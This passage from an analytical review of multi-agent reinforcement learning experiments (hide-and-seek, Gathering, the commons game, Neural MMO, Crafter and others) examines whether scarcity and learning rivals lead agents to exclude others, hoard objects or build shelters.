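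This is the clearest case of a strategy that was lost even though it was still worthwhile. By that stage, the seekers were climbing into the forts, so putting the ramps out of reach would have helped the hiders. The hiders had also shown that they could move and lock objects, but they did not learn that doing this to a ramp before building would help them much later.

An invented example shows how the critic could cause this. Suppose hiders can expect a return of 60 when the ramp is locked at the edge of the floor and 10 when it is loose, and that each happens half the time. A critic given the full state raises its prediction by 50 as soon as the ramp is locked, so the hider gets immediate credit for locking it. The ramp is also visible to a masked critic at that moment, but the hider then turns away to build, and an agent sees only unobstructed objects within a 135-degree cone in front of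 it. Once the ramp is out of view, a masked critic without a good memory predicts about 35 in both cases. The hider loses much of the credit for locking the ramp before the first box is in place, and the later difference in score looks random.

The masked critic might have succeeded with more training, and Baker and colleagues limit their claim to the scale they tested. Even so, the result shows that these strategies depended heavily on the unmasked critic, a training aid unrelated to competition or scarcity.

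Two other changes to the learning system mattered less. The default network uses self-attention, which compares the objects with one another before combining information about them. A network of similar size that only pooled the objects needed more episodes but finished training slightly sooner, because each step took less computation.

The strategies didn't depend on rivals sharing network parameters. In the main runs, all the agents used one set of parameters, with an input indicating each agent's role, so what the network learned about dragging boxes as a hider would be available when it had to drag ramps as a seeker. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own parameters, all six stages still appeared but took more experience.

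### Starting closer to the goal

Starting agents partway through a long sequence of actions can help when the full sequence is hard to find. Random starting positions sometimes do this. For example, a game may begin with a hider beside a box and the box beside a door, so that one push earns a reward. The hider can learn from these easy games and then extend the skill to harder ones. This may partly explain why randomisation helped Baker and colleagues' agents, even though it gave them more situations to master.

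*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* introduces an algorithm that stores positions the agents have already reached and restarts many games from them. The researchers explain the benefit with a modified rock-paper-scissors game. The first player scores only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends at the first draw or loss. Against random play, the chance of scoring is (1/3)ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about one game in 59,000, and neither player learns anything until the first player scores.

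Now suppose players can restart from any round they have already reached. Getting from one round to the next takes three attempts on average, so they need about 27 attempts to reach the tenth round. A single win there earns the reward and teaches the players what the last round is worth. They can then learn the value of the ninth round, because winning it leads to a position whose value they know, and so on back to the first. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, instead of 3ⁿ, and is several hundred for ten rounds.

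The researchers tested the method on their small version of the quadrant map. They started 70% of games from stored positions, favouring those where the predicted return was changing quickly or where several critics disagreed. While the hiders were learning to build forts, most of the chosen positions had them already inside the room. Later, the algorithm favoured positions with the seeker near a wall that it could climb with the ramp. The agents went through all four stages with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed.

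Both cases used the same rules and rewards. The researchers also prove that, if the underlying algorithm converges and ordinary starting positions keep appearing, training still ends at an equilibrium of the original game, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. The saving therefore comes entirely from making the strategies easier to discover.

The hiders' average scores in this version also give a rough idea of how much each strategy mattered. They scored about −20 per game when they could only run, about 30 with a fort, about 25 after the seeker learned to use the ramp, and about 40 after the hiders learned to secure it. The seeker's use of the ramp lowered the hiders' score by only about 5 points, a tenth of what they had gained from the fort, but both sides still learned to compete over the ramp. These differences are approximate because each side was also improving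 in other ways.

In a further test, the same researchers trained only a seeker, against a hider with a fixed policy. The room had no open door, so the seeker could enter only by climbing the ramp. They first gave the seeker easy starts, placing it next to a ramp that was already against the wall, and it learned to use the ramp. Well-chosen starting positions thus helped the seeker learn in a way that a gradually improving opponent might otherwise have done.

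### Flaws in the simulator

The designers' fixes for their own mistakes also serve as ablations. A penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square helped stop hiders from running away forever behind a piece of wall. That is ten times what a hider can win or lose on an ordinary step. Together with the outer walls, the penalty made forts worthwhile by removing the better option of running away. This limit on space is a kind of scarcity, but of room to flee rather than of objects.

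A boundary penalty had a different effect in the food-protection game, where hiders trap seekers in a corner. Baker and colleagues tried three versions of this penalty, which applied to hiders that went too close to the walls.

| When the penalty applied | Training before the trap appeared |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion samples |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion samples |

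The hiders learned to trap the seekers in all three versions, so the incentive remained despite the penalty, but the strategy took up to four times as much training to discover. Without the penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers, whereas with the penalty in force throughout, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

Agents also found flaws in the simulator that helped them deny resources to rivals. Dharna and colleagues recount that some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at exactly the right angle, which made the simulator force it through the wall. Seekers can still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, but they can't use one outside the walls, so a hider that could reliably remove every ramp this way would be mostly safe from box surfing.

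Box surfing depends on the rule that lets agents push themselves while standing on an object. If agents could push only from the floor, a loose box would not threaten a finished fort, and the hiders would have no obvious reason to spend preparation time locking every spare box. Locking the spare boxes is the stage that looks most like hoarding, and its value therefore probably comes from an accident of the simulator. Retraining the agents with only this rule changed would test that.

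The behaviour still meets the definition despite the accident, because the hiders took control of unrewarded objects to protect their later reward. But the accident limits what one can infer about other environments. Surf defence is evidence that agents will lock up anything a rival can use against them, but it is much weaker evidence that competition generally makes agents gather more than they need.

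Such flaws are common in physics simulators. In Kamal and colleagues' small replication with flying agents, seekers passed through walls when they hit them fast enough, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the collision penalty. Anyone who lists an environment's useful objects from its intended rules is likely to miss some.

### What repetitions cost

Shelter building took about 2,600 times as much experience to appear in OpenAI's original experiment as in the replication by Kamal and colleagues, and OpenAI's batch was about 200 times as large. Kamal and colleagues describe their replication as needing far fewer resources, but they understate both gaps by mixing units. They compare their 2.3 million steps with OpenAI's 25 million episodes, which amount to 6 billion steps. They put the gap in batch size at a factor of roughly 20 by comparing their batch of 3,072 steps with OpenAI's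 64,000 chunks, which contain 640,000 steps.

The 2,600-fold gap probably has more to do with how easy the strategy was to discover than with a more efficient algorithm. Kamal and colleagues rewarded hiders for each opening they closed, supplied one movable object for each opening, and started them on the easiest of four levels. The hiders moved to the second level after 5.7 million steps, when they had mastered the first. They were rewarded moments after closing a door, whereas OpenAI's hiders got no feedback until the preparation phase ended. The two games differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of that delay, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's large training run went into discovering the strategy.

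Faster simulators could make the original question faster to study, as long as they keep objects that agents can manipulate. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) describes an engine that simulates up to 33 million steps per second with one agent and 7 million with ten. At the lower speed, 31.7 billion frames would take about 75 minutes, not counting the time to train the networks. But these agents only move around a map and send radio messages. They can't grab, drag or lock anything, so the engine can't be used to test whether competition leads to tool use.

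A fast engine with movable boxes would let researchers run the missing comparisons with enough random seeds to trust the results. They could fix the starting positions on a map with walls, or keep the walls in the same place throughout training. In every setting where the hiders built no fort, researchers could also build one for them and test whether it raised their score.

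## Scarcity, exclusion and population size in resource-gathering games

Food-gathering games are mixed-motive, so exclusion in them is better evidence about the role of resources than exclusion in hide-and-seek. Researchers can also vary the amount of food and retrain the agents each time. If agents attack one another less when food is plentiful, the behaviour passes the third part of the test for instrumental acquisition.

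### Gathering

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a small grid world called Gathering. An agent earns +1 for each apple it picks, and the apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses reward from a hit or a removal, so using the beam passes the first part of the test.

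The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed agent stayed away. In each version, the two agents learned separately for 40 million steps. Each used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from every available action. The researchers measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Without that division, long removals would have lowered the figure by leaving less time with a target to shoot at.

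Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or agents were removed from play for long periods, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of fire changed later in training, it almost always rose.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict-cost", but the cost falls on the agent that gets hit. A longer removal gives the agent that fired more time alone with the apples, so it has more to gain from firing when the conflict-cost is higher. The term can make this result look backwards because it suggests that a higher cost would deter conflict.

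The number of shots is an imperfect measure of exclusion. An agent with no apples in reach loses nothing by firing at random, so scarcity could increase shots without increasing removals. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers matched policies trained in the most peaceful and most aggressive versions of the game against each other in the same world and recorded how many apples each collected. Most of the worlds that posed a social dilemma had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the aggressive policy earns more whatever the rival does. This is evidence that the act raises later return, which is the second part of the test, although policies trained in different worlds may also differ in how well they pick apples.

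The payoffs also show that agents had a reason to shoot besides monopolising the apples. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each of them some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Some of the aggression was therefore a response to the other agent's aggression, so the amount of shooting probably overstates how much agents would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour.

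### What a removal is worth

A short calculation shows how scarcity creates the incentive. It is an illustration, not a model from the Gathering experiments. Suppose that A apples appear per step and that one agent can pick at most h per step. Two agents that share the supply evenly each pick min(h, A/2), and an agent on its own picks min(h, A). Aiming takes c steps, during which the agent picks nothing, and the removal lasts N steps. The net gain in apples is

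N·[min(h, A) − min(h, A/2)] − c·min(h, A/2)

Suppose h is 0.5, N is 25 and c is 10. At a supply of 0.4, the agent picks 0.2 apples per step when it shares with the rival and 0.4 when it is alone. It gains 5 apples during the removal and gives up 2 while aiming, for a net gain of 3. At a supply of 2, it picks 0.5 per step whether or not the rival is there, so it gains nothing from the removal and loses 5 apples by aiming.

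| Apples appearing per step | Net gain, removal of 5 steps | Removal of 25 steps | Removal of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +4.5 |
| 0.4 | −1 | +3 | +18 |
| 0.8 | −3.5 | −1.5 | +6 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Once the supply reaches 1 apple per step, both agents can pick at full speed, so neither gains by removing the other, however long the removal lasts. Leibo and colleagues found such a limit in training, where even agents with a high discount factor did not become aggressive when apples reappeared faster than an agent could collect them.

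Below that limit, scarcity alone does not make removal worthwhile. At a supply of 0.8, the agents get in each other's way, but an agent still loses more from a 25-step removal than it gains. The gain also shrinks when apples are very rare, because there is little to monopolise. With a 25-step removal, the gain is largest at a supply of 0.5, which is exactly what one agent can pick by itself.

The calculation assumes that the shot hits and that the rival does not shoot back. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes a setting with riskier fights, in which simulated creatures earned reward by fetching bricks. In some early experiments, the winner of a fight received no reward, but the loser dropped any brick it was carrying and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds. Fights stayed comparatively rare, because most creatures did better by fetching bricks than by risking a loss. The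 author wanted more combat and added a direct reward for winning, which made fights more common. Fighting was then part of the task, so those later fights are not evidence about instrumental behaviour.

### Patience, network size and experience

The hide-and-seek ablations did not test the effect of a long horizon. In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive. The worked example shows the same trend. With a supply of 0.4 and a removal lasting 25 steps, the discounted gain is about +2.1 apples at γ = 0.99 and about −0.7 at γ = 0.9. The result is similar for the gate in the apple-patch example.

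Larger networks also made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to aggression being the harder strategy to learn. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track the rival's position and line up a shot. Network size doesn't change the benefit of removing a rival, so on this explanation it affects whether agents discover the aggressive strategy and learn to carry it out.

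The same researchers also trained agents in Wolfpack, a hunting game where a capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are close to the prey, and found that larger networks led to more hunting together. Larger networks therefore do not necessarily make agents more hostile. In both games, the larger network favoured the harder skill, which was hitting a rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so these results are weak evidence about scale in modern systems.

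The third change, enlarging the store of recent experience a DQN agent learns from, from 100,000 to 1 million steps, made agents less aggressive. The proposed reason is that extra experience helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming. This is plausible, but a larger store also holds more outdated play, which could slow an agent's adjustment to its rival. Measuring how often shots missed would help distinguish these explanations. The store is separate from the batch used for one update, which had to be large in hide-and-seek.

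### The commons game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which the agents can cause scarcity, whereas the designers set it in Gathering. Twelve agents pick apples worth +1 each, and a picked apple grows back faster when more apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth is 10% per step with at least five apples within two squares, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. With none, the patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps with one hit, and again using the beam earns no reward.

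An agent alone has good reason to leave some apples on the ground, because it will collect the regrowth itself. On a small map that a randomly moving player sometimes strips bare, a lone agent learned a sustainable, near-optimal harvesting policy, so this learning algorithm does not always lead to depletion. With eleven other agents present, however, one of them will probably take any apple it leaves.

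Training with a group went through three phases.

- **Plenty, until about episode 900.** Agents wandered, picked what they came across and gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it.
- **Depletion, from about episode 900.** The agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples were gone about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many as they had when they acted at random.
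- **Exclusion, from about episode 1,500.** Agents discovered that removing a rival left them apples that the rival would have taken. At first they did this only when apples were very scarce, and later in conditions of greater and greater abundance. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The reward, the beam and the regrowth rule stayed the same throughout, but the agents became able to strip a patch faster. This made the beam valuable, much as the hiders' forts made ramps valuable in hide-and-seek. The order of events is better evidence here than it was for ramp defence, because the agents used the beam less while it was useless and more once it became useful. However, some of the early decline would have happened anyway. One of the agents' eight actions was to fire the beam, and the share of actions chosen at random fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%.

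The harvest recovered because removals reduced the number of agents picking at any one time. This takes a lot of conflict, since keeping four of the twelve agents out of play on average would require 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, which frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. This result supports the view that removals protected the supply, but it doesn't show whether it mattered which agents were removed. Removing agents at random at the same rate would test that.

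It is less clear why agents attacked when apples were fairly plentiful. They may have learned that removing a rival early prevents a shortage later, which would make the attacks fully instrumental. Or they may have learned to fire at nearby rivals during shortages and kept doing so in other situations. Retraining the late policies with apples that always grow back quickly would show how soon the agents stop firing.

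The three phases also bear on whether opponents must be learning for an agent to have an incentive to exclude them. In this experiment, the whole group's learning created the scarcity and therefore the incentive. But eleven scripted agents that harvested just as fast would strip the same patches, and a single learner among them might also start using the beam. No run with scripted rivals tested this. Depletion also occurs with agents other than small networks trained from scratch. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of language models in a variant of the game, and every team eventually used up the apples.

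### From shooting to holding territory

To see whether an agent would claim a particular place rather than just remove rivals wherever they appeared, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and keep the others out. It collected more apples than they did and generally sustained the supply in its territory, while the other eleven exhausted the rest of the map.

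*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the outcome of the commons game as exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. That fits the main run, but the sole armed agent kept others out and then left enough apples for the supply to grow back, as the lone agent on the small map had done. Exclusion seems to have made restraint worthwhile, because the agent could expect to harvest what it left.

The armed agent had an advantage that the researchers gave it, so this run does not show that territories form among equals. For that, they gave every agent the beam and changed the walls. Three of the maps had the same apples in the same places, in four regions:

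| Map | How easy it was to keep others out | Unequal harvests? |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | Easy | Yes, but the early leader's advantage faded |
| Two more entrances to each region | Harder | No lasting advantage |
| No inner walls | Hardest | No lasting advantage |

On a fourth map, with single entrances and one richer region, the first agent to learn to exclude others kept its lead. Because the first three maps differed only in their walls, the amount of food cannot explain the inequality. Inequality is an indirect sign of exclusion, but together with the sole-tagger run it is good evidence that agents hold territory when it is easy to guard.

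The researchers also compared groups with different numbers of taggers. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers collected more than non-taggers in every mix, so each agent did best by tagging, whatever the others did. Yet the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not tag. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional one helped the taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. Tagging was thus instrumentally useful to each agent even at levels where it lowered the group's average harvest.

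### Crowding

If scarcity gives agents a reason to exclude others, adding agents to a fixed food supply should strengthen that reason. The best-known demonstration with a large population comes from *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), a platform that can run up to a million agents on one server. In its gathering game, agents learned to rush to the food and then tried to kill each other when two came close. *MAgent* describes this as competition to monopolise food, but the result is weaker evidence about scarcity than it appears, because the paper doesn't list the rewards or compare the result with a world where food was plentiful.

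Farama's *Gather*, a later version of the game with a published reward list, gives no reward for killing. Agents earn 5 for eating a piece of food and lose 0.1 for each attack and 1 for dying. Under these rewards, killing a rival would pass the first part of the test. However, agents must attack food five times to eat it, earning 0.5 each time. They use the same action on food and on each other, so an agent might learn to strike whatever is next to it and hit a neighbour by mistake. The rewards in the 2017 demonstration may also have been different. The demonstration suggests that crowded agents fight, but not that they fight because food is short.

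*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave agents +1 for every step they stayed alive and nothing for food, water or combat. Gathering food is therefore instrumental in this game, whereas picking apples in Gathering was the task itself. Each agent uses up one unit of food per step. A forest tile supplies five units and then takes 40 steps on average to recover, so an agent needs at least eight forest tiles to live indefinitely, and a population of 128 would need more than 1,000.

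Agents can also take food from each other. Every point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water to the attacker, so a close-range attack that does 10 damage can bring in as much food as two forest tiles. Agents learned to fight effectively, choosing among three kinds of attack and striking from the edge of their range. But in the main experiments, attacks automatically targeted the agent with the lowest health, so the results give less evidence that agents learned whom to rob.

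The clearest effect of crowding was that agents spread out. On a fixed map, larger populations explored more of it, and groups with separate networks settled in different regions. Suarez and colleagues made contact between agents unfavourable in these runs, which gave agents a reason to avoid each other. If attacking took little effort and carried little risk, the same crowding could lead to more fighting.

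Larger populations also produced more capable agents. The researchers trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. When they put two populations into the same world, agents from the larger one always lived longer. The number of separate networks also grew with population size, from one to eight, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. The researchers call competition a "curriculum magnifier" and argue that it produces complex behaviour only if the environment supports it.

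Moving away can also lead agents to resources they would not otherwise find. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) trained agents on separate islands. When a group did well on an island, more of its members started there in later episodes. In one game, the agents are young clams that swim until they settle, after which they cannot move. A settled clam earns reward by filtering food, and it earns more beside a nutrient patch, but these patches are more than ten steps away.

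A lone clam learns to settle immediately. Each step of swimming reduces its reward, so unless it happens to reach a patch, it earns more by settling a step earlier. On a crowded island, clams whose shells touch get no food, so they have a reason to swim apart, and some then come across the patches.

The trained clams were tested alone, so crowding could not affect the value of a patch. Clams trained on islands with changing populations swam straight to the patches. Clams trained alone never learned to do this, even with the same settings, and a curiosity bonus produced only occasional visits. Training with a constant population of 32 also worked, but less consistently, and the clams later went back to settling immediately.

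This result is unusually good evidence that rivals can help agents discover a resource without making it more valuable. Here, crowding did so by making the obvious option worse. The result is not evidence of instrumental acquisition, since the nutrients themselves bring reward and the clams cannot drive others off.

In a second game in the same paper, agents have much less reason to exclude each other. They eat two kinds of shrub, each of which slows the growth of the other, and they earn more by sticking to one kind. An agent that eats only the first kind therefore benefits from neighbours that eat the second. Populations with four separate networks collected more per agent than populations with a single shared network, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to specialisation. Adding agents to the same land need not increase competition if they can use different parts of the supply.

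Later work has used much larger populations, though without reinforcement learning. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), more than 60,000 agents could reproduce, mutate and die out, with no explicit reward. Some came to prey on others, and some travelled long distances to extract resources. Selection can evidently produce such behaviour too, but it favours whatever leaves more descendants, so the result doesn't support a claim about reward.

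### Scarcity without a way to exclude

Several recent studies vary resources in worlds where agents can't shoot or exclude each other, and find other responses. In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025), foragers with small internal stores of food moved closer together than well-supplied ones. The researchers set the stores directly and tested the trained foragers with no food patches present, so crowding around food cannot explain the difference.

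Agents can also gather in one place because each has learned to seek food. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) reports that cooperators, the agents that contribute to a shared supply, learned to move towards richer neighbouring patches. When the researchers removed this preference from the learned rule, the clusters disappeared. Clustering was much weaker when defectors, which do not contribute, learned at the same rate as cooperators. It measured 7.9 on the study's index, compared with 24.7 when only cooperators learned.

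Agents may also respond to scarcity by producing more. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) studies this in a world where agents share the food supply and cannot keep others away from it. Scarcity can also cause congestion. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had AI agents decide at each step whether to try to use a resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a mix of models both made overload more likely, but the formation of factions reduced the risk.

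Agents in these worlds have no means of excluding others, so the absence of seizure cannot be used to infer whether they would have seized resources if they could. Shortage does change their behaviour, in ways that depend heavily on the available actions. Relatedness between neighbours might also matter. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes an experiment, not yet a result, in which agents gain from the success of their genetic relatives. It predicts that scarcity would narrow the circle of relatives they helped and turn more distant ones into targets.

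### Exchange and tolerated theft

Agents can sometimes get more from a rival by trading with it than by removing it. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world with fruits and greens on opposite sides of the map. An agent earns 1 point on a step when it eats both foods and 0.1 when it eats only one. During the day, it has time to empty one patch. At night, it loses up to 10 points per step in the dark, so the four agents gather around a campfire with the food they have collected.

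The agents had no trading action and no weapon, and could only pick food up and put it down. For about 55,000 rounds of training, they returned to the fire each night and ate their own food. Then they began to trade. Two agents would each drop half a unit of food on their own square, change places and pick up what the other had left. Agents got no reward for dropping food or for picking up food another agent had dropped, so they benefited from the exchange only through the better meal it made possible. Garbus and Pollack estimate that one swap added about 4.5 points.

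Trading by changing places protects an agent from being cheated, because the agent stays close enough to take its own food back if its partner offers nothing. When the researchers took control of one partner and made it cheat, the other withdrew its offer in every pair they tested. An outside agent under the researchers' control was more successful, stealing from seven of the eight pairs.

Trade depended on the nighttime penalty. When the maximum penalty was cut from 10 to 3, agents exchanged less and stayed out later to collect both foods themselves. With no penalty, some agents dropped food they didn't need, but others rarely gave anything back. Garbus and Pollack attribute this mainly to the long idle periods around the fire, which gave agents time to discover trade by chance. But the penalty also made collecting both foods alone less rewarding, so it affected the value of trade as well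 as the chance of discovering it. Limiting how much of each food an agent could pick, with no darkness, would separate these two effects.

Trade also required a moderate shortage of food, as removing a rival did in the worked example. With too little food, agents ate it before they could trade, and with too much, they could live on leftovers while they collected the other kind the next day.

In one of the five main runs, the agents divided the patches unevenly, and one of them had little to offer in exchange. Before trading with its partner, another agent would drop some greens for this third agent, which went to collect them and left the pair alone. When the researchers took control of the giver and withheld the gift, the third agent moved into the space the traders needed and got in their way until the exchange failed.

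Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from anthropology in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it. The same pattern appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal amounts of the two foods. The intervention shows that the third agent's behaviour depended on the gift, but not that it was using obstruction as a threat. It may have gone to the nearest place where food was likely to appear, which would also have put it in the traders' way.

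## Whether tools and shelter are used without a learning opponent

In almost every experiment described so far, the agents that seized objects or drove others away were training alongside other learners. Baker and colleagues say this competition created the incentive for this behavior. Testing that claim requires removing the learning opponents and seeing whether agents still pick up the boxes.

### Novelty in place of a rival

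Baker and colleagues made one such comparison themselves. They put agents on a floor with the same kinds of objects, dropped the game of hide-and-seek, and rewarded the agents for reaching unfamiliar states. In the simpler version, an agent that reaches state S for the Nth time receives

0.1/√N(S)

The first visit to a state earns a reward of 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01, so the agent has to keep finding states it has rarely seen.

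Positions and speeds vary continuously, so an agent would almost never see exactly the same state twice. Baker and colleagues therefore turned each state into a coarse code. They divided the range of each number, such as a box's x-coordinate, into 30 bins and gave each bin a random string of 16 digits. They joined the strings for each object, then kept the largest digit in each place across all objects of the same type, so that swapping two boxes left the code unchanged. N is the number of times that code has come up.

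The results depended on what the code contained. A lone agent moved the boxes most when the code contained only their two-dimensional positions, and less when it also contained rotation and velocity. Agents also moved the boxes substantially less when there were one to three of them and the code was built from everything they could observe.

This may be because tracking more variables creates many more states for the agent to discover. One box's position can be in any of 30² = 900 cells. If rotation and velocity add three more numbers, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million. The agent can then reach new states by turning a box on the spot or nudging it at a different speed, without taking it anywhere. If the agent's own position also counts, it can collect the bonus by moving around without touching a box.

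The second bonus, random network distillation (RND), rewards prediction error instead of using counts. One network with fixed random parameters produces an output for each state, and a second network learns to predict that output on the states the agent visits. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states. With the full set of observations, RND did slightly better than counting.

Baker and colleagues conclude that count-based exploration works in a complex world only if someone picks out the interesting variables by hand, which self-play does not require. This is a fair point about exploration methods, but it is little evidence about whether agents need a rival before they seize useful objects. A novelty bonus directly rewards moving a box, so the behaviour fails the first part of the test. The boxes were also of no use to these agents, because nobody was looking for the agents.

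The comparison changed both the reward and the opponents. If the agents had ignored the boxes completely, the cause might have been either the lack of opponents or the lack of a reward for hiding.

### A seeker that does not learn

A better control would keep the floor, boxes, ramps, preparation phase and visibility reward, but use seekers whose policy never changes. Baker and colleagues report no such run.

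The hiders' incentives would depend on when the seeker's policy was frozen. Against a seeker that had only learned to chase, hiders would have a reason to build forts but not to lock ramps. A seeker frozen after it had learned to climb ramps would give them a reason to do both from the first game, which could be harder to learn because neither a fort nor a locked ramp brings much reward without the other.

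Researchers could also save copies of the seekers at intervals during an ordinary run, then train new hiders against those copies in the same order. The seekers would improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the new hiders did. If the hiders still learned to build forts and then to lock ramps, seekers that improve would be enough to produce these behaviors, even without adapting to the hiders.

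Such a study should record more than whether forts appear. *Lomekwi* (2026), which examines tool discovery by language-model agents, has a useful way of splitting up the result:

S = C·R·E + G

S is the chance of solving the task. C is the chance that the agent at some point holds all the parts of the tool. R is the chance that it builds the tool once it holds them, and E is the chance that it succeeds once it has built it. G is the chance that it succeeds without the tool. The study includes a slower route that doesn't need the tool, so that building it is a choice.

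A hypothetical agent with C = 0.5, R = 0.2, E = 0.9 and G = 0.3 solves the task in 39% of games. It builds the tool in only 10% of games, and wins 90% of those and a third of the rest. The tool appears to help a lot, and the agent's weak point is that it seldom assembles the parts. However, the games in which it builds the tool may be easier to begin with, so giving it a finished tool would be a stronger test of whether the tool helps.

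Two experiments come close to the missing control. In one, a small hide-and-seek game, a seeker with easy starting positions learned to climb a ramp against a hider with a fixed policy. The seeker got no reward for touching the ramp.

The other is a task that Baker and colleagues designed to test what hide-and-seek players had learned. In Shelter Construction, a single agent has three long boxes, five square boxes and 150 time steps in an empty room. A cylinder stands somewhere in the room, and 100 rays run towards it from evenly spaced points along the walls. At each step, the agent loses 0.001 reward for every ray that reaches the cylinder. The rays are rather like 100 seekers standing still at the walls.

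Agents that started this task with random parameters reached the same final reward as agents that had first trained in hide-and-seek, and got there slightly sooner. An agent that has never had a rival can therefore learn to shield something with boxes as well as one that has competed for a long time. The boxes give no reward themselves and are useful only because they block the rays.

The task is easier than hide-and-seek because the cylinder can't run away, which leaves boxes as the only way to protect it, and because the agent immediately gets credit for each ray it blocks. A box that stops ten rays for the last 100 steps reduces the loss by a full point, out of a maximum of 15. Hiders get no such early or partial credit. Equal final rewards don't show how complete the shelters were, but the result is fairly direct evidence that agents can learn to build shelters against a fixed threat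 when feedback is quick.

### Zombies at night

Richer single-agent environments have moving hazards. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, and can collect wood, stone, coal and iron to make tools. Zombies roam the grassland, and there are more of them at night, when the player also sees less. The zombies follow fixed rules, so they don't improve during training.

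Hafner trained an agent for 50 million steps with DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of the world and trains the agent inside that model. The agent learned to hide in caves at night. It also dug its own caves and closed the entrances with stones. Sometimes it planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. These behaviours look much like building shelter and guarding a food supply, although the agent had no learning opponent.

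Whether building a shelter in Crafter counts as instrumental depends on the reward. A player earns +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements. It also gains 0.1 for every health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for every health point it loses. Building a shelter is not an achievement, but placing a stone and waking up after sleep are, and a player does both when it spends a night in a sealed cave.

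The rewards for placing a stone and waking up don't explain the sealed caves very well. Agents are rewarded only for the first stone they place in an episode, and the reward is the same in an open field. They hardly need a shelter to wake up, since agents that acted at random did so in 93.6% of episodes. The achievements probably made it easier to learn to place stones, but they don't reward agents for surrounding themselves with stones.

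The health term also matters less than it appears to. A player that loses five health points and later recovers them gets −0.5 and then +0.5. For a player that starts with the full nine points, the term can reduce an episode's undiscounted return by at most 0.9. Much of a shelter's value must therefore come from keeping the player alive to unlock more achievements.

Suppose a shelter raises the chance of surviving the night from 60% to 95%, and a survivor can expect four more achievements about 300 steps later. The shelter then adds 1.4 to the undiscounted return, which is worth about 1.04 at γ = 0.999 but only about 0.07 at γ = 0.99. Both agents have a reason to build, but the agent with γ = 0.99 would do so mainly to protect its health points, because losing them reduces its reward immediately and recovering them raises it only much later.

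The sealed caves therefore pass the first part of the test reasonably well. The evidence on the other two parts is thin. Hafner describes the behaviour from watching the agent but doesn't report how often it built shelters or how much longer they kept it alive. He also didn't retrain the agent without zombies, or with zombies that can walk through stone.

Crafter also has a benchmark with no reward from the game, where agents train on intrinsic motivation alone. Hafner tested RND and Plan2Explore, which seeks out situations that it expects to learn from. These are the shares of episodes in which agents reached some of the achievements during the first million steps:

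| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 92.7% |
| Place a crafting table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 85.7% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Place a stone | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 29.0% |
| Wake up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.8% |

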